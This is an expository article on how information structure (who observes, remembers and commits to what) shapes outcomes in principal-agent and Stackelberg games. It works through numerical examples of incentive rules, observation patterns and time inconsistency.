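# Information structure in dynamic principal-agent games

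## What is a principal-agent game, and what does its information structure record?

A principal-agent game is a mathematical model of delegation. The principal wants a task done and sets the terms, and the agent carries out the task and bears its cost. For example, the principal and agent can be shareholders and a manager, or an electricity supplier who sets prices and a customer who decides when to run the washing machine. By convention the principal is "she" and the agent "he". Their interests overlap only partly, and each sees only part of what the other knows and does. Even when the task, its costs and its value stay the same, the principal can get very different results depending on who observes what, and when.

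Two fields have studied the model, mostly separately. In economics it belongs to contract theory, where the principal influences the agent by paying him according to his action or according to the outcome alone. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018) describes the second case as harder and more realistic. Kenneth Arrow first treated the subject formally in the 1960s, and the version now standard goes back to papers by Bengt Holmström in 1979 and by Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart in 1983. Control engineers built on the work of Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described a market in which one firm fixes its output first and a rival responds. Marwan Simaan and Jose Cruz extended his idea in 1973 to games that unfold over time, and Tamer Başar and Geert Jan Olsder's textbook *Dynamic Noncooperative Game Theory* became the usual reference. In that literature the principal is a "leader"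 and the agent a "follower", and the leader need not pay the follower, since she can also influence him through her own later moves. Broadly, the engineers specify more carefully than the economists what each player observes at each date, but they treat payment less fully.

Suppose an agent can work carefully or quickly for a principal. Careful work costs him 1 and succeeds with probability 0.9, while quick work costs him nothing and succeeds with probability 0.5. Success is worth 10 to the principal and failure is worth nothing. She can pay him but he cannot pay her (limited liability), he can refuse the contract and get 0, and he breaks ties in her favor. This is a two-action case of the model in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026), where every action has a cost and a probability for each outcome, and both parties care only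 about expected amounts. Careful work brings in 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average, which leaves 8 after the agent's cost. Quick work leaves 5. Careful work is therefore better for the pair by 3, but the agent bears its cost and the principal collects the gain.

### Trees, information sets and strategies

A game tree sets out who can do what, and in what order. Each node is a position in the game and belongs to one player or to chance. Each branch from it is an action, and each complete path ends in a payoff for every player. In the example the principal announces terms, the agent picks careful or quick work, chance decides between success and failure, and the principal pays.

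The branches alone do not show what the players can see, so game theorists group the nodes into information sets, each made up of positions that the player about to move cannot tell apart. The lecture notes for MIT's *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2024) illustrate this with Kuhn poker, a two-player game with a three-card deck. A player who holds the middle card does not know whether her opponent holds the high card or the low one, so those two positions lie in one information set. All the positions in a set must belong to the same player and offer the same actions, because different actions would let the player tell the positions apart. No play of the game may pass through the same set twice.

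A game has perfect information if every information set contains exactly one position, as in chess, and imperfect information otherwise, as in poker. The delegation example has perfect information if the agent sees the terms and the principal sees both how the agent worked and how the work turned out. It has imperfect information if any of these is hidden from the player who must move next.

An action is what a player does at one position. A strategy is a rule that gives an action for each of the player's information sets, including those that play never reaches. Suppose the principal can pay either 0 or 1. If she sees only whether the agent worked carefully or quickly, she has two information sets and four strategies: always pay, never pay, pay only for careful work, and pay only for quick work. If she sees nothing, she has one information set and two strategies, to pay or not to pay. She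 can no longer pay only for careful work, because a strategy cannot depend on what the player does not observe. A payment that is the same whatever the agent does gives him no reason to choose one action over another.

The same device records memory. A player has perfect recall if, whenever she moves, she remembers everything she has observed and done. Suppose a principal audits either the accounts or the stock on Monday, and does so again on Tuesday, having forgotten Monday's choice. She could toss one coin in advance to choose between two written plans, "accounts on both days" and "stock on both days". This is a mixed strategy, a lottery over whole strategies. Or she could toss a coin afresh each day, which is a behavioural strategy. The single toss always gives the same audit twice, whereas the daily tosses give different audits half the time, and no change in their odds can reproduce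 the even chance between the two written plans. With perfect recall, every mixed strategy has a behavioural strategy with the same effect. This result is Kuhn's theorem, and Sakos (2025), in *Foundations of Extensive Form Games*, examines its consequences for the existence of equilibrium.

### Equilibrium and commitment

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Buchholtzer and De Lara (2025) illustrate it with the prisoner's dilemma in *Games in Product Form for Demand Response Modelling*. The police question two prisoners separately. If both keep silent, each serves half a year; if both betray, each serves five years; if only one betrays, that prisoner goes free and the other serves ten years. Betrayal shortens a prisoner's own sentence whatever the other does, so mutual betrayal is the only Nash equilibrium,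 although both would prefer mutual silence. John Nash published the concept in January 1950, and by October Kuhn (1950) had cited it in *Extensive Games*, his work on games in tree form.

In games with a sequence of moves, some Nash equilibria rest on empty threats. Suppose the principal can make a binding offer to pay for careful work, and the agent's strategy is to work carefully only if she offers at least 3. Her best offer is then 3, because she keeps 9 − 3 = 6, against 5 from quick work. Careful work is also his best response to that offer. Neither gains by changing strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if she offered 2, he would lose by carrying out his threat, since careful work would still earn him 1 and quick work nothing. A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such cases by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, meaning every self-contained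 remainder of the game that starts from a single recognisable position.

Subgame perfection adds few restrictions when players cannot tell positions apart, because no subgame starts in the middle of an information set. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium adds beliefs. At each information set, the player assigns a probability to each position in it. Her strategy must be optimal given those probabilities, which must follow from the players' strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. Suppose the principal sees a failure but not how the agent worked, and must decide whether to pay for an investigation. If his strategy is to work quickly half the time, the probability that he works quickly and fails is 0.25, and the probability that he works carefully and fails is 0.05, so she should believe with probability 5/6 that he worked quickly. If his equilibrium strategy is always to work carefully,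 she must attribute the same failure to bad luck. If careful work could never fail, a failure would have probability zero under that strategy, so Bayes' rule would not apply and the definition would allow any belief about how he worked.

Commitment is the power to announce a strategy and be bound by it later, even when departing from it would benefit the player. Suppose the principal in the example sees how the agent worked but can pay whatever she likes afterwards. By then his work is done and any payment is a loss to her, so she pays nothing. He foresees this and works quickly, and she ends with 5 even though she observes everything relevant.

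In a Stackelberg equilibrium the leader has this power, and she commits to the strategy that is best for her given that the follower will respond with whatever is best for him. In Stackelberg's own setting, two firms sell the same product. Suppose the price is 4,000 minus their combined output and there are no costs. If the firms choose simultaneously, each produces about 1,333 units and earns about 1.78 million. If one firm commits first and the other sees its choice, the leader produces 2,000 and earns 2 million, while the follower produces 1,000 and earns 1 million. Once the follower has settled on 1,000, the leader could earn 2.25 million by cutting back to 1,500. But a follower who expected that cut would have produced more than 1,000, so the leader gains from committing first only because she cannot change her output later.

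### What has to be specified

The information structure of a game specifies everything each player knows, observes and remembers at each point where they move. In a principal-agent game, this includes whether the agent sees the principal's rule before acting. For example, a game in which the principal announces a bonus differs from one in which she writes down the same bonus but keeps it secret.

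The information structure must also specify whether, before she moves, the principal sees the agent's action, only its result (hidden action, or moral hazard), or neither. The timing matters because a principal who discovers careless work after the payment has cleared can't base that payment on what she learned.

The information structure also records who knows the state of the world, which is everything that affects the payoffs but that neither party chooses, such as the difficulty of the task or the agent's skill. Both parties may know it, or only one, or neither. The case in which the agent knows it and the principal does not is called hidden information, or adverse selection. The information structure must also specify what each party remembers. In Buchholtzer and De Lara's running example, a supplier sets electricity prices once, and a customer decides every day for a year how much of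 his consumption to shift to off-peak hours. The modeller chooses whether the customer remembers all past demand or sees only the current day's, and the strategies available to the customer depend on that choice.

Modellers often leave some of this unstated. A leader cannot work out her best strategy without knowing how the follower will respond, so she needs to know his preferences as well as his options. When Buchholtzer and De Lara rewrote a 2019 article on electricity pricing in their own notation, they found a tacit assumption that the supplier knew how reluctant her customers were to change their habits. The customers' beliefs about the supplier were missing from the article, so Buchholtzer and De Lara put a question mark in the corresponding equation.

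### Witsenhausen's information fields

Their notation comes from the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen, who in 1971 proposed a way to write down information without drawing a tree. He called his decision makers "agents", which is easy to confuse with the principal's agent. Each makes exactly one decision, so a player who moves repeatedly counts as several. The supplier and her customer become 366 decision makers, one for her and 365 for him.

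The construction starts from the set of all combinations of a state of the world and one action for each decision maker. Each decision maker has an information field, which is a collection of subsets of that set. These subsets are the events that he can recognise as having happened or not when his turn comes. If there are finitely many combinations, a field sorts them into cells, and the decision maker cannot distinguish between combinations in the same cell. A strategy is a function from combinations to actions that is constant on each cell. A decision maker's field may not depend on his own action.

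The delegation example fits this scheme if chance draws a number from 1 to 10, careful work succeeds on 1 to 9, and quick work succeeds on 1 to 5. Ten numbers and two ways of working make twenty combinations, leaving aside the payment, which the principal's field cannot include. If she sees how the agent worked, her field has two cells of ten. If she sees only the result, it has a cell of fourteen successes and a cell of six failures. Five of the six failures come from quick work, which gives the 5/6 in the earlier calculation. If she sees nothing, all twenty combinations lie in one cell and she must pay the same in all of them.

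This description does not specify who moves first. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier, 2021) contrasts Kuhn's trees, where the order of play comes first and information second, with Witsenhausen's approach, which reverses them. In one of the paper's examples, Alice chooses top or bottom and Bob chooses left or right. Bob's field has a single cell, while Alice's separates left from right. Bob must move first, because Alice cannot observe a choice he has not yet made. If neither player's field depends on the other's action, the fields do not determine an order, and the two may as well move simultaneously. In a tree, the modeller would have to put one of them first arbitrarily and then hide that move from the other.

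On a tree, any set of strategies leads to exactly one outcome, found by following the branches. With information fields, a set of strategies may lead to no outcome or to several. Suppose Alice and Bob, each choosing between two options, could observe each other's choice. If Alice's strategy is to match Bob and Bob's is to mismatch Alice, no pair of choices satisfies both. If each tries to match the other, two pairs do. Witsenhausen therefore added a condition he called causality, which requires that the decision makers can be ordered so that nobody's information depends on decisions made after their own. The order may differ between courses of play. He proved that causality ensures a single outcome, but he also found a non-causal model with a single outcome. Andersland and Teneketzis, in *Information Structures, Causality, and Nonsequential Stochastic Control I*, later derived more general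 conditions, which suggest exactly when a finite game can be drawn as a tree.

The standard principal-agent cases can be stated as conditions on fields. An earlier paper, *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Intrinsic Form* (Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier, 2020), describes a Stackelberg game as one in which the leader's field depends at most on the state of the world, and the follower's at most on the state and the leader's action. In its version of hidden information, the principal's field omits the state and may include the agent's action. In its version of hidden action, the principal's field may include the state but may not depend on the agent's action in any way. This is stricter than economists' usage because it rules out even the two-cell field of successes and failures.

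Fields can also describe memory. A player has perfect recall if the field at each of her decisions contains her earlier fields and actions. Control theorists use a related condition across decision makers. *A Universal Dynamic Program and Refined Existence Results for Decentralized Stochastic Control* (2018) gives the usual definition, under which an information structure is classical if everyone who moves later has all the information of those who moved before. With hidden information, the structure is not classical whenever the principal moves after the agent, because she still lacks something he knew.

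### Two limiting cases

Suppose first that the principal sees how the agent worked and must make the payments she announced. She offers 1 for careful work and 0 for quick work. The agent nets 0 either way, so he makes the choice she prefers and works carefully. She collects 9 on average, pays 1 and keeps 8. She cannot do better, because 8 is the most the two can gain together and the agent will not accept less than 0.

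The usual assumption that the agent settles ties in the principal's favour is a convenience, and almost nothing in the example depends on it. Buchholtzer and De Lara distinguish an optimistic leader, who expects the follower to settle ties in her favour, from a pessimistic one, who expects the opposite. A pessimistic principal who offered exactly 1 would expect quick work and a return of 5. If she offers 1.01 instead, careful work is strictly better for the agent, and she is left with 7.99. She has no best offer, because a smaller margin above 1 always leaves her with more, but she can get as close to 8 as she likes. Dütting and colleagues likewise defend the usual assumption on the ground that a slight change in the terms would break the tie in the principal's favour.

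Now suppose that she sees neither the action nor the result before she pays. The payment must then be a fixed sum. Careful work costs the agent 1 and brings him no extra pay, so he works quickly. Since he would do that without pay, she pays nothing and gets 0.5 × 10 = 5. She can still commit, but this doesn't help her, because she can promise only a flat payment. The agent ends with 0, just as he did when she saw everything. The principal loses 3 and nobody gains it, because the careful work that would have produced it no longer takes place.

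If she sees the result but not the action, and her promises still bind her, she can get at least 5 and at most 8. She can get 5 by ignoring the result, and there is only 8 to share.

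## What can the principal achieve if she sees the agent's action before she moves?

In the first limiting case, the principal who kept 8 announced her payments before the agent chose how to work, and paid him after she had seen his choice. *Information Structure, Stackelberg Games, and Incentive Controllability* (Ho, Luh and Muralidharan, 1981) separates these two steps and defines the leader as the player who announces a strategy first, regardless of who acts first.

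One-period games fall into three cases. In all of them the principal announces her strategy first, so the agent knows it when he acts, but the order of their actions differs. In the normal case she acts first and the agent sees her action before he chooses his own, as when Stackelberg's firm fixes its output before its rival does. In the reversed case she acts after seeing what he did. For example, a road authority publishes a toll for every level of traffic, waits for drivers to choose their routes, and then charges them. In the simultaneous case, both act without seeing each other's action. Her action can depend on his only in the reversed case, which is also called a reverse or inverse Stackelberg game. A strategy that uses this dependence is called an incentive strategy.

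A small example shows how much the order of moves matters. The agent (the follower) chooses a number f, and the principal (the leader) chooses a number l. Her payoff is −(f−1)² − l², and his is −f² + l. She wants f = 1 and l = 0, while he wants f = 0 and l as large as possible. So f is like effort and l is like a payment, or a fine if it is negative. If she moves first, he chooses f = 0 whatever l is, because l is added to his payoff. She therefore sets l = 0 and gets −1. The result is the same if they move simultaneously, because she cannot observe f and must choose a single number l.

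Ho and colleagues give two reasons why a principal would want to see the agent's action first. The action affects her payoff, so she wants to influence it. It may also reveal something he knows about the state of the world that she does not. Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn (2012), in *Reverse Stackelberg Games, Part I*, point out that the first reason also applies in an ordinary Stackelberg game, because the agent's action affects the principal's payoff there too. The reversed order gives her more power to influence that action.

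### Constructing the rule

Control theorists had long thought that games of this kind were difficult to solve. Then, around 1980, Başar and Selbuz, Papavassilopoulos and Cruz, and Tolwinski independently solved versions with several periods. In these solutions the leader did as well as if she had chosen both players' actions herself. The techniques looked very different, but Ho and colleagues showed that they all relied on the same simple idea.

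The principal first finds the team optimum, the pair of actions she would choose if she controlled both players. In the example it is f = 1 and l = 0, which gives her a payoff of 0. She then announces a rule under which she plays her part of the pair if the agent plays his, and moves away from it in proportion to any deviation by him. Here the rule is l = A(f−1), and she chooses the number A so that f = 1 is his best response. His payoff under the rule is −f² + A(f−1), whose derivative, −2f + A, is zero at f = 1 only if A = 2. With l = 2(f−1) his payoff becomes −(f−1)² − 1, so he chooses f = 1 and she gets 0.

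The agent ends with −1, whereas he had 0 when the principal acted first. Groot and colleagues call the term "team optimum" slightly misleading because it refers to the best outcome for the leader and ignores the follower's payoff.

A cruder threat would also work. She could announce l = 0 if f is exactly 1 and l = −2 otherwise. His best deviation would be f = 0, which would leave him with −2, so he would still comply. But if he slipped to f = 0.99, she would have to set l = −2 and lose 4. Under the linear rule, she would respond to the same slip by setting l = −0.02 and lose only 0.0004. Ho and colleagues wanted to avoid severe penalties because a penalty that also hurts the leader may not be believable.

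One application of the method is electricity pricing, where the company announces a tariff and the customer then decides how much to consume. Suppose the company can supply at most 6 units, generating q units costs it q²/4, and a regulator limits its profit to 3 per unit sold. The company's best outcome is to sell all 6 units at the maximum profit of 18, which requires revenue of 27. It can get this with a fixed charge of 3 and a price of 4 per unit. The customer's gain is then 6q − q²/2 − 3, which is greatest at 6 units.

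### What the principal has to know

The rule compares what the agent did with what he should have done, so the principal must be able to work out what he should have done. Suppose her ideal f is now x, which is 1 or 2 with equal probability. Her payoff becomes −(f−x)² − l², and his is unchanged. If both know x, she can announce l = 2x(f−x). He then chooses f = x and she gets 0. The slope has to change with x, because under l = A(f−x) with a fixed A he would choose A/2 in both cases. Ho and colleagues met the same difficulty in larger problems, where a fixed slope often has too few coefficients to satisfy all the conditions. A slope that varies with what the principal observes can often solve the problem, even when it may look as if only an infinite penalty would work.

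Now suppose that only the agent knows x. The principal's rule can depend only on f, and x does not appear in the agent's payoff. If he has a single best action, he takes it whether x is 1 or 2. The principal then does best by steering him to 1.5, which leaves her with −0.25. The construction therefore works only if the principal knows everything the agent knew when he acted. This is the classical information structure described earlier, which Ho and colleagues call nested. Hidden information rules it out.

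Another method is based on work by Groves and Loeb on firms with several divisions. Headquarters must divide a resource between divisions A and B, and only each division knows how profitably it could use its share. Headquarters asks both for a report and commits to the allocation that would be best if the reports were true. It also promises A a bonus equal to the profit B would make according to B's report, adjusted by an amount that A cannot influence. Apart from that adjustment, A receives its own profit plus B's reported profit. If A reports truthfully, headquarters chooses the allocation that maximises this sum, so A cannot gain by lying, even if it knows that B has lied.

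### Refusal and commitment

The agent in the example ends with −1 because the model does not let him refuse the contract. Economists normally include a participation constraint, which requires the contract to leave the agent at least as well off as if he refused it. Groot and colleagues note that this constraint does not appear directly in the engineers' formulations.

The principal can achieve considerably less if the agent can refuse. Suppose refusing gives him 0 and her −1. To make him accept, she must set l to at least f², so the best she can get is the maximum of −(f−1)² − f⁴, which is about −0.29, at f ≈ 0.59 and l ≈ 0.35. She can achieve this with the rule l = 1.18f − 0.35, under which the agent's best action is f ≈ 0.59 and his payoff is 0. A ban on fines would have the same effect as a right to refuse, because the agent could then always secure 0 by choosing f = 0. For the same reason,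 the principal in the first limiting case kept only 8 of the 9 that careful work brought in.

The result also depends on commitment. Suppose the principal has announced l = 2(f−1) and the agent chooses f = 0 anyway. The rule requires l = −2, which gives her −1 − 4 = −5, whereas l = 0 would give her −1. If she were free to reconsider, she would choose l = 0 after any f. An agent who expected this would choose f = 0, and the principal would get −1, the same as if she had acted first. Without commitment, seeing his action gains her nothing, as with careful and quick work.

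If the agent cannot refuse and responds as the theory predicts, the principal never has to carry out her threat. He chooses f = 1, and her rule then sets l = 0, which she would choose anyway. If he can refuse, she needs commitment even when he complies. After he chooses f ≈ 0.59, the rule requires her to pay about 0.35, which leaves her with −0.29, while paying nothing would give her −0.17.

The linear rule punishes a small deviation less harshly than the crude threat does, but it is no more credible after a large deviation. The companion survey, *Reverse Stackelberg Games, Part II* (2012), reports that the work it reviews on punishment strategies does not establish how much carrying them out hurts the leader.

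### When a linear rule is enough

*Existence and derivation of optimal affine incentive schemes for Stackelberg games* (Zheng and Başar, 1982) gives general conditions under which an affine rule (linear with a constant term) can bring about the principal's chosen pair of actions. The argument is geometric. With f on the horizontal axis and l on the vertical, the pairs that the agent likes at least as much as the target, f = 1, l = 0, lie on or above the curve l = f² − 1. The line l = 2(f−1) touches this region only at the target. Once the principal has announced this line as her rule, the agent can only reach pairs on it, and every other pair on the line is worse for him than the target.

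The argument requires the agent's payoff to respond to the principal's action near the target, since otherwise she cannot influence his choice. It also requires the region of pairs he prefers to be convex (without dents) and to curve away from the line at the target. The slope of the line is then minus the derivative of his payoff with respect to f, divided by its derivative with respect to l. At the target these derivatives are −2 and 1, which gives the slope of 2 found earlier.

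A linear rule can fail if the region of outcomes the agent likes at least as much as the target has the wrong shape. Suppose the target is f = 1 and l = 0, and the agent's payoff is −√f + l, with f at least 0, so that each extra unit of effort lowers his payoff by less than the one before. A linear rule through the target must have slope ½ to make the derivative of his payoff zero at f = 1. But under that rule, l = (f−1)/2, his payoff equals ½(√f−1)² − 1, which is lowest at f = 1, so he prefers every other effort level. The principal can still reach the target by threatening l = −2 for every other action, but not with a linear rule. *Existence conditions for an optimal affine leader function*, by Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn, extends the geometric conditions to regions that are not convex or smooth, for one-period games without uncertainty.

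Zheng and Başar also considered a principal who sees only part of what the agent does. Suppose he divides his effort between a main task f and a side task g, and his payoff is −f² − g² + l. Hers is −(f−1)² − g² − l², so she wants no effort on the side task. If she sees both f and g, the rule l = 2(f−1) again gives her 0. If she sees only the total, he will split any total evenly, because that minimizes f² + g². The best total for her is then 1, which she can induce with l = (f+g) − 1, and she gets −0.5. If she saw nothing, he would make no effort and she would get −1.

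The general method follows the same steps. The principal works out how the agent would behave given each thing she might observe, finds the best outcome consistent with that behaviour, and then applies the linear construction to the observation instead of the action. Under similar conditions, this gives her the best result her information allows. The observation must be exact, so the method does not cover noisy observations.

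In one example, the agent controls a physical system for one unit of time and the principal controls it for the next. She sees only the state of the system when she takes over. From this she can calculate a weighted total of the agent's actions. One optimal rule adjusts her planned control by 0.69 times the difference between this total and its target. Another rule varies the adjustment over time and does equally well.

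Başar (1984), in *Affine Incentive Schemes for Stochastic Systems with Dynamic Information*, added uncertainty. Both players share some information about the state, the principal may also have private information, and she sees the agent's action. He showed that, under conditions much like the earlier ones, she has an optimal rule that is linear in the agent's action, although it need not be linear in the other information. The rule l = 2x(f−x) has this form because it is linear in f for each x, but not linear in x. In Başar's numerical example, at least two such rules are optimal, including one where the strength of the principal's response depends on her private information and one where it does not.

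### Errors, costs and computation

The principal needs to know the agent's payoff to choose the slope. If effort costs him 1.2f² instead of f², the rule l = 2(f−1) leads him to choose f ≈ 0.83, and she gets −0.14 instead of 0. There are often many optimal rules, and Groot and colleagues describe work in which Cansever and Başar choose one that is less sensitive to such errors, adding a curved term if necessary. In the example, she could announce l = 2(f−1) − 4(f−1)². An agent with the expected cost would still choose f = 1, while the agent with the higher cost would choose about 0.96 and leave her with −0.008.

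The curved rule requires harsher punishment. After f = 0, the principal would have to set l = −6 instead of −2. In *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design*, Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026) prove a related general result for several agents, where each agent's penalty is a convex function of his own action alone. Among such rules that achieve the principal's target, the linear one gives the smallest penalty at every action. A principal who doubts both her knowledge of the agent and her willingness to punish therefore has to compromise between the curved rule and the linear one.

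She can also try to learn the agents' preferences. Vasileiou and colleagues propose that she alternate between rules designed to reveal these preferences and rules based on her current estimate of them. The error in her estimate then shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds. The proof assumes that the agents play the Nash equilibrium of the game she sets in each round, but an agent who realised she was learning from him might prefer to mislead her.

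The early work also took the principal's target as given. *Optimal Functional Incentives for Control* (Matt, Bolognani and Dörfler, 2026) observes that this work generally ignored what the principal pays for the incentives. Those payments matter in schemes such as the Swiss grid operator's voltage support programme, which pays power plants and distributors according to a fixed formula while they respond to the state of the grid. When the principal has to pay, the best target depends on what it costs to induce, as it did when the agent could refuse and the principal settled for f ≈ 0.59.

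Finding the best rule can also be hard. Groot and colleagues compare the task with bilevel programming, in which one optimisation problem contains another as a constraint. Bilevel programming is NP-hard even when every function is linear, so researchers do not expect to find a method that solves every large case exactly in reasonable time. Most exact results assume convex costs (equivalently, concave payoffs) and few restrictions on what the players may do. The 2012 survey found little work on how close an approximate rule comes to the best one. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) offers an algorithm for several agents who may each have more than one best response. It converges to a stationary point, where small changes to the rule bring no first-order improvement, but a very different rule might still be better.

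## How does information over many periods change what the principal can promise?

When a game lasts many periods, the principal can respond to the agent's work while it is under way. She also has many chances to abandon the rule she announced. What she can achieve therefore depends on what the players observe and remember from one period to the next, and on how long her announcement binds her.

### Four information patterns

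Suppose the agent maintains a machine for a year and the principal sets his budget every month. The machine's condition depends on his work, her spending and chance. Control theorists call this condition the "state" of the game. It changes with the players' actions, unlike the state of the world described earlier.

Let x₁ be the machine's condition in January and xₖ its condition in month k. Under an open-loop pattern, the players know only x₁, so the principal has to fix all twelve budgets in January. Under a feedback pattern, each budget can depend on the current condition, xₖ. Under a closed-loop pattern without memory, the players know both x₁ and xₖ. Under a closed-loop pattern with memory, they know the whole record, x₁, …, xₖ.

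The principal's memory matters because different histories can lead to the same condition. If a machine is in fair condition in June, the agent may have neglected it until it declined, or repaired it after a breakdown. Only a principal who remembers the whole record can treat the two cases differently.

These definitions follow Staňková and De Schutter (2011), in *Stackelberg Equilibria for Discrete-Time Dynamic Games*, except for the memoryless case, which they do not list. Usage varies in older work. Cruz (1975), in *Survey of Nash and Stackelberg Equilibrium Strategies in Dynamic Games*, calls a strategy "closed-loop" if it uses the current state, and notes that many fields treat "feedback" and "closed-loop" as synonyms.

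### Leading for the whole game or one stage at a time

A principal with full commitment announces her strategy for the whole year in January, and the agent responds to all of it. Alternatively, she may announce only the current month's budget, let the agent respond, and decide again the next month. One solves this second game backward, starting with what both players would do in December for every possible condition of the machine. Their November choices follow from what they expect in December, and so on back to January.

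Stagewise leadership usually gives the leader a lower payoff than commitment for the whole game. But Zheng, Başar and Cruz (1984), in *Stackelberg Strategies and Incentives in Multiperson Deterministic Decision Problems*, note that it is easier to compute, and that it copes better with disturbances because the leader can revise her policy at each stage. They also point out that a leader who commits for the whole game, but can base her actions only on the current state, usually has no single strategy that is best from every starting point.

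### What each pattern is worth

*Closed-Loop Equilibria for Stackelberg Games* (Hernández, Hernández-Santibáñez and colleagues, 2024) compares the patterns in one small example. Output starts at 1 and changes for one unit of time, at a rate equal to the two players' combined effort plus random disturbances. Each player receives the final output minus the cost of their own effort, which is half the square of that effort per unit of time. The follower can choose any effort from 0 to 3, and the leader any effort from −10 to 10, where negative effort reduces output. The leader cannot pay the follower, so she can influence him only through her own effort.

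If she could dictate both efforts, she would choose 1 for herself and 3 for him. She would get 4.5 and he would get 0.5. The table gives the average payoffs in equilibrium.

| What both players observe | How she leads | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting output and disturbances (open-loop) | Whole game | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Current output and disturbances (feedback) | Stagewise | 2.5 | 2.5 |
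| Starting and current output, and disturbances (closed-loop without memory) | Whole game | 3.73 | 1.48 |
| All past output, but no disturbances (closed-loop with memory) | Whole game | Between 3.73 and 4.5 | Between 0.5 and 1.48 |
| All past output and disturbances (closed-loop with memory) | Whole game | 4.5 | 0.5 |

In the open-loop game, the leader's plan cannot respond to output, so each extra unit of the follower's effort raises final output by exactly 1. He therefore increases his effort until its marginal cost is 1, which happens at an effort of 1. The leader also chooses an effort of 1. A stagewise leader does no better, because the follower would choose an effort of 1 whatever she did at that moment. Hernández and colleagues warn that the open-loop and stagewise patterns need not give equal payoffs in other games.

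In the third case, the leader can make her effort depend on output. She announces that she will work at a rate of 1 + k(X − X̂), where X is actual output and X̂ is what output would have been, given the disturbances, if the follower had worked as she wanted. If he works harder at time t, output rises, so she works harder too and output rises further. Each extra unit of output he adds at time t grows to e^(k(1−t)) units by the end. He therefore raises his effort to e^(k(1−t)), up to a maximum of 3. As long as he does so, X equals X̂ and her effort stays at 1. This incentive strategy works through the state, since she responds to his effect on output.

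A larger k makes him work harder, but she must be able to carry out the rule if he disobeys. At k ≈ 1.67, her effort would fall to its limit of −10 by the end of the game if he did nothing. With this k, he works at 3 for about the first third of the game and then gradually slows to 1. The published formula for her payoff appears to contain a sign error, so the 3.73 in the table comes directly from the efforts that Hernández and colleagues derive. They could solve this case only with a cap on k, so the best payoff under this pattern may be higher.

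A leader who sees the full history of both output and disturbances can calculate the follower's effort at every moment by subtracting the disturbances and her own contribution from output. She can then demand an effort of 3 and threaten to cut her own effort from 1 to −1 whenever he does anything else. At an effort of 3 he contributes 3 and bears a cost of 4.5, a net loss of 1.5 per unit of time, whereas an effort of 1 would give him a net gain of 0.5. The threatened cut would reduce his payoff by 2, just enough to cancel the difference.

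In practice the leader seldom sees the disturbances, so low output may mean either bad luck or little effort. Hernández and colleagues solve this case numerically and find that the leader does better than under the capped memoryless rule, even though that rule uses the disturbances. They do not rule out that the capped memoryless rule could do better with other costs and limits.

### Replacing the history with one number

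A rule that can depend on the whole path of output is hard to optimise directly because there are so many possible paths. Hernández and colleagues replace the path with the follower's continuation value, Y. At any moment, Y is the final output he expects minus the cost of his remaining effort.

The leader chooses the starting value of Y and a sensitivity Z, which may vary over time and determines how much Y rises when output rises by one unit. The follower works until the next unit of effort costs him Z, so his effort equals Z as long as Z lies between 0 and 3. Under this response, Y changes according to

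dY = ½Z² dt + Zσ dW,

where dt is a short interval of time, dW is the disturbance during it and σ is the size of the disturbances. The first term is positive because the cost of effort he has already made drops out of Y. The leader can calculate Y from output alone, without seeing either his effort or the disturbances.

When the game ends, no effort remains and the follower receives the final output, X. The leader must therefore choose Z and her own effort so that Y = X at the end, whatever the disturbances have been. Mathematicians call this a stochastic target problem. It involves only the time, X and Y, so she no longer has to track the whole path.

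This shows why she cannot demand an effort of 3 throughout. If Z is always 1, each disturbance changes X and Y by the same amount, but the follower makes only the open-loop effort of 1. If Z is 3, he works at 3, but each disturbance changes Y by three times as much as X, and she has to close the resulting gap by the end with her own effort. Because that effort is limited, the gap Y − X at time t must stay between −9.5(1−t) and 10.5(1−t). If it reaches either bound, she has to set Z to 1 and work at one of her limits until the end. Raising the limit on her effort from 10 to 15 widens the range and lets her demand high effort for longer. Economists use the same variable, called the promised value, in contracts with payment, where the principal can settle the final balance in money.

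### Why a good plan stops being good

In the example, every payoff above 2.5 requires the leader to keep to her rule even when it hurts her. Under the memoryless rule, if the follower did nothing, she would have to end at an effort of −10, which costs her 50 per unit of time and also lowers output. If she could reconsider, she would go back to an effort of 1.

A plan is time-inconsistent if it is optimal at the start but stops being optimal later, even though the player's preferences have not changed and nothing unforeseen has happened. A promise can influence the agent only until he acts. After that, keeping it is still a burden on the principal but can no longer change what the agent did.

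Simaan and Cruz (1973), in *Additional aspects of the Stackelberg strategy in nonzero-sum games*, examined leaders whose strategies depend on the state as well as on time. Cruz drew on that work to explain that the follower has no reason to change his strategy as long as the leader keeps to hers. But a leader who may recalculate at intervals will often prefer a new plan each time, so she may carry out only the first part of each one. Cruz therefore recommended stagewise leadership, in which the leader has no reason to replan because every later decision is already optimal when she reaches it.

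He suggested applying it to an economic policy problem that Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott had presented at a conference in 1973. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) then made the inconsistency of optimal plans a central topic in economics. Taxation is the usual example. A government that wants firms to build factories promises to tax them lightly, but once the factories are built, a higher tax will not undo the investment. Firms that foresee the higher tax build less.

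The same thing happened in the example of careful and quick work, where a principal without commitment paid nothing even though she saw how the agent had worked. Suppose she now has to spend 0.5 on checking the finished work to see whether he worked carefully. She announces that she will check it and pay him 1 if he did. If she is bound by this rule, he works carefully and she gets 9 − 0.5 − 1 = 7.5. But once he has finished, the check and the payment would cost her 1.5 and bring her nothing. Without commitment she does neither, so he works quickly and she gets 5, as before. A more accurate check would not help her, because she would not use it.

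In a lasting relationship, both parties may want to abandon the contract. *A dynamic principal-agent problem as a feedback Stackelberg differential game* (Long and Sorger, 2009) studies an agent whose unobserved effort builds up a stock, such as a firm's customer base. Payments can depend on the current stock but not on its history, because neither the parties nor the courts remember anything except the starting level.

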